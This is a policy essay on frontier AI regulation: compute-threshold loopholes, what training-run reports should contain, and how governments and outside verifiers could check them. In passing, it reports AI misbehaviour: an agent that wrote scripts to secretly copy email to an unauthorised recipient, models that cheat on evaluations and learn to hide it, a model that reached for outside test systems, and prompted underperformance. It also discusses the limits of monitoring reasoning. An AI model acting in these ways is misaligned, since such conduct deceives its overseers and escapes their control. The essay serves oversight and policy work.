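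Under the Kill Switch Act's cost test, a developer can train a larger model before the Act applies as chips get cheaper, even though cheaper chips do not make the model safer. The invented run uses about 167 million chip-hours. If cloud companies charge $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $333 million and passes the $100 million mark on day 21, after 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price halves, it passes the mark after 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold in the other US laws. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide the market price, so a developer near the mark could not be sure in advance whether the Act covered it.

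ARI's spending test would exclude almost nobody today. At the same $2 price, a run of exactly 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million. The test would start to matter if training became cheap enough for universities to cross the compute threshold.

### A rich laboratory with no revenue

A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train models for years without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, began with roughly this plan. If such a laboratory used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, it would have only the basic duties under SB 53, and it would not have to publish a transparency report unless it deployed a model.

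The FRONTIER Act only partly closes this gap. Its large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and earned nothing would have only the basic duties. The bill does not define gross revenues, so it is unclear whether interest counts. If it does, the same laboratory could enter the large tier by holding $2 billion of investors' money at 4% interest, which would bring in about $240 million over 36 months. Congress could avoid the question by using spending alone for this tier, as ARI does for all its duties.

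The Kill Switch Act would not cover the laboratory, because it applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earn $500 million from it. It might also not cover unreleased models at companies with huge sales. The bill refers to revenue from "such technology", so if officials had to apply the test to each model separately, a research model that escaped before release would be exempt because it had earned nothing.

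### Splitting a run

Suppose three unrelated companies split the invented run, each training the model in turn with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes, so the model crosses 10²⁶ operations while the second company is training it. The first company is never covered, though it performed a third of the training operations.

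Even the second company could argue that SB 53 does not cover it. The law's definition of a developer refers to compute that "the person" has used, and this company has used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations itself. A court might reject that reading because the law also counts compute from the original run. The argument is weaker under the FRONTIER Act, which omits the phrase.

Companies under common ownership would find splitting harder, but not impossible. Both texts combine the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and the federal bill also combines their spending, but neither expressly combines their compute. The federal bill's definition of an affiliate also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers control "through an intermediary", so read literally it excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

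A developer could also train three separate models with 8 × 10²⁵ operations each and have them work together as one product. A per-model compute threshold would miss this. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do and includes systems that combine several models. The bill lapses in January, like the other pending bills.

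### More reinforcement learning on an older model

Cumulative counting works well when a developer trains an older model further. If a company pre-trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total passes 10²⁶ and the new version counts as a frontier model. A law that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of training compute.

It is unclear which compute to count in reinforcement learning, because the model uses compute both to generate attempts at a task and to learn from them. Suppose a model with 10¹² parameters took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train. Generating 10¹³ tokens of attempts takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and learning from all of them takes another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but a developer that didn't count generation would report only 9 × 10²⁵ and stay below the threshold. The phrase "computing for"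 reinforcement learning probably covers both steps, but neither text makes this explicit, and a one-sentence regulation would settle the question.

### A small model trained on a large one's outputs

Engineers call this distillation, and it is the easiest way to stay under the threshold. Suppose the invented model writes 10¹³ tokens of worked solutions and a company uses them to train a model with 10¹¹ parameters. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the US threshold, and the cluster described above would finish the training in less than two days. The small model would probably be worse at most things, but it could learn much of the large model's skill in a narrow field such as hacking.

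SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not mention the compute used when another model writes the training data. A recital to the EU's AI Act does count the generation of synthetic data towards a model's total compute. Writing those 10¹³ tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to put the small model over the EU threshold. The recital is hard to apply when the company bought the outputs from someone else and does not know how large the original model was.

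The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers cover distillation: an order against a named model would extend to any model later trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, unless the order said otherwise. But the bill gives officials no routine way to learn that such models exist, because developers that have only ever trained small models have no duty to report.

### An open-weight model that others modify

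When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them and continue the training. Suppose a start-up with five employees fine-tunes the invented model using 10²² operations, a tiny fraction of the original compute. Both US texts count the original run's compute toward the new model's total, so the start-up's version is arguably a frontier model too.

SB 53 refers to compute that "the person" has used, which suggests that the start-up is not a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, and its lowest tier has no financial test, so the start-up might have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. If many people modified the same model, officials would receive many reports and learn little from most of them.

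The European Commission's guidelines avoid this with a rule of thumb that a company modifying a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which for the invented model means 8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is sensible for most fine-tuning, but it has a serious weakness because someone can strip a model's safeguards with very little compute. A better rule would combine the one-third test with a separate duty for companies that knowingly remove safeguards from a frontier model and offer the result to others.

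### Should regulators be able to lower the threshold?

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance level had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, another developer could match the hypothetical model with less than 10²⁶ operations after about ten months, and with 3 × 10²⁵ after two years.

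Algorithmic progress may be much slower for small developers than the measured rate. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far less than people assumed. This makes it risky to predict when a model trained with 10²⁴ operations will become dangerous, but it does not show that 10²⁶ will remain the right threshold.

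Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only increase them. This restriction appears deliberate, since the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the power in the same way. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If those advances made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to take this into account but could not lower the thresholds to cover the model.

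One reason to allow increases is that, as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross 10²⁶ with models well behind the best, and reports on those models could distract officials from the ones that matter. With a limit on lowering the threshold, small developers also know that an official cannot bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. Their concern is reasonable, but advance notice could ease it. Under the bill, a change to the thresholds could take effect only 180 days after publication, and Congress could require the same notice, or longer, before a decrease.

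California's legislators had a similar dispute. The Assembly analysis shows that they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a covered developer, again in response to opposition. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt them. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then require new legislation.

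The Kill Switch Act would give officials more freedom than either. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could broaden or narrow them, but would have to consider the burden on small businesses. ARI also wants regular adjustment, and eventually a definition based on capabilities.

Any of these reviews would need people who can judge how much a new training method changes the risk. The August 2026 essay *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no budget and no special authority to hire technical staff. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for an existing government centre to do much of the same work. Trahan's rewrite could change the funding and the rule on thresholds.

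Regulators should be able to lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, because dangerous abilities may come to require less compute to train. But lowering it for everyone is a crude response to one worrying small model, and a definition based purely on capabilities would come too late to start a duty on day 1 of a run. The EU's AI Act avoids both problems by letting the Commission amend the compute threshold and also designate a particular model below it if the model's capabilities or reach justify the same duties. A US law could likewise keep 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold and let officials add individual smaller models, on published evidence and with a right of appeal.

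## What should a report on a training run contain?

Once a law has settled which developers and runs it covers, it has to specify what those developers report. The fullest list so far comes from Belfield, who started from a promise. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" and to share details with their governments that they could not make public. Belfield proposed that, before a run, a company could disclose:

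- the expected start and end dates;
- the expected compute;
- the kinds of training data;
- the expected capabilities and risks;
- the plan for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, owner, energy source and total power of the computing cluster;
- the security measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

For most of these items, Belfield describes a benefit and a commercial cost but leaves open whether the public or only the government should receive the information, and a statute has to specify which. The list dates from early 2025, and developments since then justify adding misbehaviour seen in training, how much of the research AI does, and the conditions under which the developer would stop.

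### Four filings

The developer would file the first report, a notice, at least 30 days before the run, so that officials have time to read it and outside testers can prepare. The developer would not have to wait for a reply, because requiring one would turn the notice into a licence.

The company would then send short updates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the planned pre-training compute, and another when reinforcement learning begins. It would also report any result outside its own forecast within five working days. Compute is a better basis for timing the updates than the calendar, because it tracks a model's abilities more closely. A 69-day pre-training run could start and finish between quarterly reports. Companies that follow the EU code would mostly be sending results they already had, because the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits them to light tests during training.

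A fuller report would follow at the end of training. If staff started using an early version for ordinary work before then, the developer would file what it had and complete the report later.

Finally, the developer would report on internal use every month while the model was more capable than anything it sold, and every quarter after that. The reports would start out monthly because California's quarterly summaries can arrive too late. Illinois also requires periodic summaries of internal-use risks, according to BillTrack50. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028.

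### Dates and compute

Officials need a run's planned dates and compute to decide whether a legal threshold applies and when government testers should be free. They can also check the figures with simple arithmetic. Suppose the developer of the invented 69-day run reported its 100,000 chips and its dates correctly but gave the compute as 8 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 2.4 × 10²⁶. The chips would then have averaged 13% of their maximum speed instead of 40%. Breakdowns could explain the difference, but officials should ask the developer about it, especially since the reported compute is below the US threshold.

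A correctly calculated compute total can still mislead, because it does not reflect better training methods and may leave out the compute used to generate practice attempts or synthetic data. The developer should therefore list those two uses separately.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a form for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, and the form covers training time and compute. But apart from the EU's early notice requirement, no law now in force requires a developer to report its plans for a particular run.

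The regulator should get the exact plan at once. The public should get it when the model is released or six months after training ends, whichever comes first, so that plans for models a company never releases are also published. Rivals could use earlier figures to estimate a release date and costs. To prepare, schools and job centres need to know what a product can do and when it will arrive. The start date of a training run reveals little about either, so early publication would help them less than Belfield argues.

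The cluster's location should go only to the regulator and the independent verifier. Belfield doubts that companies can keep it secret for long, because a one-gigawatt cluster is economic only for frontier training and its power supply is often visible in satellite images. But an attacker who knew both the location and the dates of the training run would know when to attack.

### Data that could teach dangerous skills

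A developer would state whether its training data include material such as biological sequences or code for breaking into computers, and what it filtered out. This information helps officials decide which tests matter most and which specialists they need. Belfield would also include the developer's steps against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training set.

A model trained on filtered data can still learn a skill the filters were meant to exclude, because they miss things and a model can combine harmless facts. It can also learn to hack by practising during reinforcement learning, without reading any manuals on it. The developer should therefore list the types of practice task as well as the types of data.

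EU signatories describe their training methods and data in general terms when they release a model. A narrower statement, made before each run and limited to dangerous skills, has been proposed but not adopted. Companies guard their datasets closely, and Belfield mentions the allegation that more openness would expose copyrighted material they had scraped. The narrower statement would avoid most of that dispute, since a regulator can learn that a dataset contains virology papers without learning who supplied them. The verifier should be able to sample the data itself. The public needs only a sentence on whether the developer filtered out hazardous material.

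### Predicted and measured capabilities

Before the run, the developer would forecast the model's score on each dangerous skill at each reporting point, with a range. Officials could use these forecasts to judge whether stronger safeguards will be ready by the time the model needs them. The forecasts would also test how well the developer understands its own training. Officials should keep old forecasts and compare them with the results, because a developer could avoid awkward surprises by always forecasting high scores.

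The EU code requires a weaker version of this. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, but only for the company as a whole, not for each run.

Existing law covers measured capabilities better, though only at release. The European Commission code goes much further than California's published summaries. Signatories must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the model's serious risks, explain how they ran and scored each test, compare the scores with human performance where possible, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let a reader see whether the model solved a problem or found a way round it. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would also require machine-readable summaries, which would make it easier to compare developers.

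A score can be too high because the answers were in the training data, or too low because an unfinished model follows instructions badly. The test may also be too simple. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in longer conversations.

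The regulator should get the scores at every reporting point, and the verifier should get the full transcripts. The public should get a summary at release. The summary should not list the dangerous tasks the model does best, because that list would mainly help people who wanted to misuse it.

### Misbehaviour during training

This field covers things a model did that nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task, deceiving its supervisors or seeking access it didn't have. Officials could use it to decide when to ask for transcripts, and also to question a plan to give the model wide permissions inside the company.

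OpenAI disclosed a case of this kind on 18 November 2026. After its context (its working material) was reset, one of the company's agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as believing, without being certain, that the cause might be training meant to help models resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads). Several developers may use similar training, and a regulator that received reports from all of them could see whether the problem recurred.

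Raw counts of cheating are easy to misread. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It checked the monitor against examples people had identified by hand, but still described its counts as lower-bound estimates. A falling count may not mean that a model is cheating less. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that a model penalised for cheating sometimes just gets better at it.

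Developers should report how many times their monitor caught the model cheating and what share of known cases the monitor catches, and they should measure that share again for each new version of the model. Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times in 100,000 attempts and the monitor catches 80% of the cases. The developer reports 800. After more training, the model cheats 900 times in the same number of attempts, but less obviously, and the monitor catches 40%. The developer now reports 360, a fall of 55%, although cheating has fallen by only 10%.

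No law requires developers to report a model's misbehaviour continuously during training. EU signatories describe a model's tendencies at release, and incident rules cover some serious events. The regulator should receive the rates of misbehaviour and the worst examples, while the verifier needs the logs. The public should get a summary after training, because publishing every example during a run could reveal weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed.

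### Security of the model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Before a run, officials need to know whether the developer can protect the weights, and whether it needs government help.

RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield notes that the highest is hard to reach because it requires tighter control of hardware and software and more vetting of staff. Reporting a single level makes companies easy to compare, but it can hide a weak point, such as weights that are stored safely but exposed on the machines where staff use the model. The level may also reflect protection against outsiders when the threat comes from the model itself. The EU code covers this case by treating a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat.

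The frameworks that California requires cover weight security only in general terms. Signatories to the EU code must report their security goal and measures in detail, but only at release. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Requiring developers to report a security level for each run in advance would be new.

Belfield would give the public confirmation that a developer's security is sufficient and give governments the details. But even the regulator should probably not hold all of them, because a government file listing the security gaps at every frontier developer would be a prime target for spies. The regulator could receive the security level and the date by which the developer will fix any serious gap, and the verifier could inspect the gaps on site.

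### How much of the research AI does

The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November about the growing use of AI to build the next models. According to Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of the letter, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Many of the letter's figures come from the developers themselves.

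These two measures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's counts tasks and OpenAI's counts effort. An agent can spend six days on work that a researcher then throws away. Neither measure shows how much of the work anyone checked. The letter warns that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can review, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors could pass into later models. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of changes to training code and data that no person had reviewed. A reviewer may approve a change after a quick glance, so the verifier should examine a sample of the reviews.

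This information would help officials judge how soon the next model might arrive and whether the reporting schedule is still fast enough. It would also help the verifier decide where to look. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the possible full automation of AI research among the problems that California still has to address. EU signatories must describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to use AI in development over the next six months, but they do not have to quantify this use. A common measure may come from Britain, where the institute plans to draft voluntary standards on the transparency of automated research. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

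Developers could publish the main figures with little harm, since the figures concern the pace of the whole field more than any one product. Developers should also give the regulator a list of the unreviewed steps in a run.

The monthly reports on internal use would update these figures and add the model's permissions, including whether it can reach the internet, change training code or start other agents without approval. Two companies using equally capable models may face very different risks if only one lets its model edit the code that trains its successor. Permissions can change within days, so the developer should report the widest access the model had at any time in the month.

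### When the developer would stop

The developer would state in its notice which results would make it pause the run, who would decide, and how long a shutdown takes. If one of those results occurred and training continued, officials could ask why. The developer should measure the shutdown time in a drill, because a written plan might not have revealed the two and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed in September 2026.

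The EU code comes closest to requiring this. Signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and their report at release must describe foreseeable conditions under which that judgment would no longer hold. Frameworks under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover decisions to deploy a model or use it internally, but neither text mentions the decision to continue training. In 2024, the California Legislature passed a stricter bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but the governor vetoed it. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully.

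A developer could make its conditions so vague or extreme that no result would ever meet them, or change them during the run. The conditions should therefore name a test and a score where possible, and the developer should have to explain any such change. The conditions should also be public, because a promise is harder to abandon when customers, employees and rivals have read it, and because publishing them reveals little about how the model works.

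### Who should receive what

Apart from the EU and California rules in the second column, everything in this table is a proposal.

| Field | What current law requires | Public | Regulator | Independent verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and compute | EU: notice above 10²⁵ operations; compute records on request | At release or six months after training | Exact plan and cluster location, before the run | Cluster records |
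| Data and practice tasks | EU: general description at release | Whether the developer filtered hazardous material | Hazardous categories and task types | Samples |
| Predicted capabilities | EU: estimates for the company as a whole | Comparison with results, at release | Forecast for each reporting point | Method behind the forecast |
| Measured capabilities | California: summary at release. EU: full results at release | Summary at release | Scores at each reporting point | Full transcripts |
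| Misbehaviour | EU: description of tendencies at release | Summary after training | Rates, worst cases, monitor's accuracy | Logs |
| Weight security | California: general practices. EU: details at release | Whether it meets the developer's own standard | Level and dates for repairs | Full inspection |
| AI's share of research | EU: description at release, no figures | Main figures | All figures and unreviewed steps | Samples of human reviews |
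| Stop conditions | EU: general criteria for accepting risk | Full text | Full text and drill results | Records of decisions |

The public should also learn in advance who will test the model. Belfield expects little resistance because companies already name their testers after training. Early publication would expose a company that had hired no testers or had given its testers only a few days.

### A specimen report

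Pre-training for the invented run lasts from 11 January to 21 March 2027. The developer files its notice on 11 December 2026 and reaches half of its planned compute on 14 February, day 35. This sample report uses RAND's security levels.

| Field | Notice before the run | Update at 50% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11 January to 21 March | On schedule |
| Compute | 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips | 1.2 × 10²⁶ used |
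| Data | 4 × 10¹³ tokens; biological sequences removed, public hacking code kept | No change |
| Hacking test, 200 tasks | Forecast: 20% at this point (range 15–25%), 28% at the end | **34% (68 tasks)** |
| Misbehaviour | Monitor caught 45 of 50 known cases | 3 alerts in 2,000 attempts; staff confirmed 2 |
| Weight security | Level 3; level 4 planned for May | No change |
| AI's share of research | AI did most of the work in 25% of tasks; people reviewed all changes to training code | No change |
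| Stop condition | Pause if the hacking score reaches 40% before security reaches level 4 | Not met |
| Outside testers | Two organisations, 20 working days each, from April | No change |

The hacking score warrants a question. The developer has not met its stop condition, but the model is already better at hacking than the developer expected it to be at the end of the run. If the model keeps gaining 8 percentage points for each doubling of compute, as the forecast assumed, it will reach 40% after about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, on day 59 (10 March), and finish at 42%. Level 4 security is not due until May.

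That projection is rough because, with only 200 tasks, the model's true success rate could be anywhere between about 27% and 41%. At 27%, the model would finish the run at 35% and never meet the stop condition, while at 41% it would already have met it. The forecast of 20% is well below that range, though, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the forecast and the test result.

The regulator could ask for the test to be repeated with tasks written after the developer collected the training data. If the score falls to about 20%, the model had probably seen some of the answers in training. If it stays near 34%, the developer should explain how it will reach level 4 before day 59 or confirm that it will pause. Training can continue while the developer answers, so the request adds only a few days of testing. The regulator needs the forecast and the stop condition to interpret the 34%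 score.

### How far can officials trust the results?

A high score on a dangerous task is better evidence than a low one. Once the developer has ruled out cheating and leaked answers, a high score shows that the model can do the task, while a low score shows only that it did not do it during the test. The European Commission code covers models that recognise an evaluation and deliberately perform worse, and requires signatories to use methods that reduce this risk. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises findings that the AI Security Institute published in December 2025, which showed that models could underperform when prompted but gave no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. Those findings are a year old and cover older models. A regulator should not relax a safeguard because of a low score alone.

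Sometimes the transcript matters more than the score. In one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and a report giving only the score would have recorded a failed task. But the model had kept trying to cheat and had run code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

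To understand such behaviour, testers often read a model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. This is becoming less informative. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated in May.

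Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning may therefore mean less for next year's model than for this year's. Developers should say whether each finding rests on the model's actions, its visible reasoning or both. They should also report how often the model solves hard tasks without showing its reasoning. The EU code already gives less readable reasoning as an example of what signatories should report at release. Developers should include the same information in their updates during training.

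An honest report can still rest on weak tests. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but AGORA's copy of the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The FRONTIER Act bans only statements that a developer knows to be inaccurate. A company that ran a poor test and accurately reported a reassuring result would probably break neither rule. A company that tested more thoroughly would report more misbehaviour and might appear more dangerous. Officials should avoid ranking developers by how much misbehaviour they report, and treat a low count from an untested monitor as missing information.

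The institute wrote in its November letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Some fields in a training-run report, such as compute, weight security, permissions, human review and the time needed to stop a run, do not depend on how a model behaves in a test. Officials should rely more on these fields as test results become harder to interpret, and should question any plan to give a model wide permissions mainly because it scored low on tests of dangerous skills.

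## How could a government check the reports, and what may developers withhold?

Suppose a law required a full report on every training run, and the company with the invented 69-day run filed one in March 2027 with three faults. The report lists pre-training as 23 days, which implies 8 × 10²⁵ operations and puts the run below the US threshold. It omits that the model found an employee's password and used it to read files it was not supposed to see. It also gives a hacking score of 20%. The company measured that score honestly, but its test cut the model off after ten minutes on each task, and with more time the model would have scored 42%.

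Officials have five main ways to check such a report, and none would reliably reveal all three faults.

| Method | False training time | Missing password episode | Weak hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yes, if the auditor sees the cluster's logs | Yes, if it is in the logs and the auditor reads them | Only if the auditor may judge the test itself |
| Government testing | No | No | Yes |
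| Protected employee disclosures | If someone who knows comes forward | If someone who knows comes forward | If a tester objected to the time limit |
| Cloud and chip suppliers' records | Yes, unless the developer is its own supplier | No | No |
| Subpoena or inspection | If officials already suspect it | If officials already suspect it | Partly: the test records show the time limit |

### Testing, invoices, employees and subpoenas

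Government testers can set harder tests than the company did, but they can't tell from a finished model how long its training took or what it did during training. They also need to know that they have the right model, because a company could submit a more cautious version than the one its staff use. One safeguard is a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights. If any weight changes, so does the hash. Someone still has to visit the company to compare the submitted model's hash with that of the model in use.

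In the US, such testing is voluntary under President Trump's June order, and the terms are confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish them. While the terms are secret, outsiders can't judge how much a successful review means.

Supplier records are the best check on the training time. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, and their invoices would show about 167 million chip-hours for this run, whereas 23 days on the same cluster comes to 55 million. To hide the difference, the company would need its supplier to falsify accounts too. But invoices don't show what the chips were used for, so the company could claim that it spent the other two thirds of the chip-hours serving customers. This check also works badly for a company such as Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres.

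A government would most likely learn of the password episode from an employee, because somebody had to decide to leave it out of the report. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who tell the authorities or managers about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the episode while repairing a server might not qualify.

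A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. The FRONTIER Act would open a confidential channel for incident reports from any member of the public, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who used it. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public. Congress should restore the whistleblower protections that the sponsors dropped in July, because employees can reveal things that a company has kept out of its records.

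Subpoenas and inspections let officials obtain material that a company has not volunteered. But officials need some idea of what to ask for, and the Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that a business must normally have a chance to contest a demand for its records before it is penalized for refusing. Because of these limits, subpoenas are better for investigating an incident afterwards than for stopping one.

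The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can issue investigative subpoenas under general state law. The FRONTIER Act contains no subpoena power, and critics are right to object. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US set up in 2022 to study major hacks, also had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. The administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks.

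### The FRONTIER Act's two levels of audit

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on outside audits. A very large developer would face both checks in this table, which is based on the U.S. House of Representatives text.

| | Yearly audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Question | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices adequate? |
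| Who carries it out | Any third party with demonstrated competence | A verifier licensed by the Under Secretary |
| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary; the developer may restrict notes and copies and require work on its premises | The same on request; security limits must be narrowly tailored, and the report must describe any material limit on access |
| Conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the fee may not depend on the result | Licensing rules on conflicts, funding and independence from the AI industry |
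| Reports | Once a year | At least every six months, sent to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |

If the company's framework allowed ten minutes per task, the yearly audit would miss the weak hacking test, because the company would have followed its framework. The verifier could still call the test inadequate. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to judge it. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. It would refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

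Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this division. He compares the yearly audit to checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, and the verifier's work to judging the essay's argument. The second task takes far more effort, so he thinks it should apply to the largest companies. He also likes that the bill writes no technical standards into law, since they would soon be out of date. Licensed verifiers would instead compete on the quality of their methods.

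Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the methods exist. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A good result on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to game the benchmark. If she is right, a verifier could confirm that the logs are complete and that people read the alerts, but would have to judge adequacy largely by opinion.

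The bill makes that judgment harder by defining mitigation as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Safety engineers have no special skill in forecasting benefits, and a very useful model could pass while carrying more risk than a less useful one. The verifier's list of specific deficiencies would probably be more useful to officials than its overall verdict.

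It is also hard to keep verifiers independent, because developers choose and pay them, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. The bill's main safeguard is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had assessed turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But the bill also makes them immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence is nearly the only thing they have to fear. If only two or three firms held licences, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one.

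The lack of a subpoena power matters less for the very largest developers, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident, and could demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials. A smaller developer that reported an incident would face no such follow-up unless the Attorney General sued it.

The bill appropriates no money for any of this work. It would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the register of disclosure statements. Licensing verifiers and reading their reports would have to compete for funding with everything else the Commerce Department does.

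### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has already done the kind of work a verifier would do, reviewing Anthropic with the company's consent. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. A compliance audit would not have checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

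The most ambitious of these reviews is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, records of code written, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

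METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate based only on scores from the company's benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no sign, though without confidence, of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months.

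The public can check little of this reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster.

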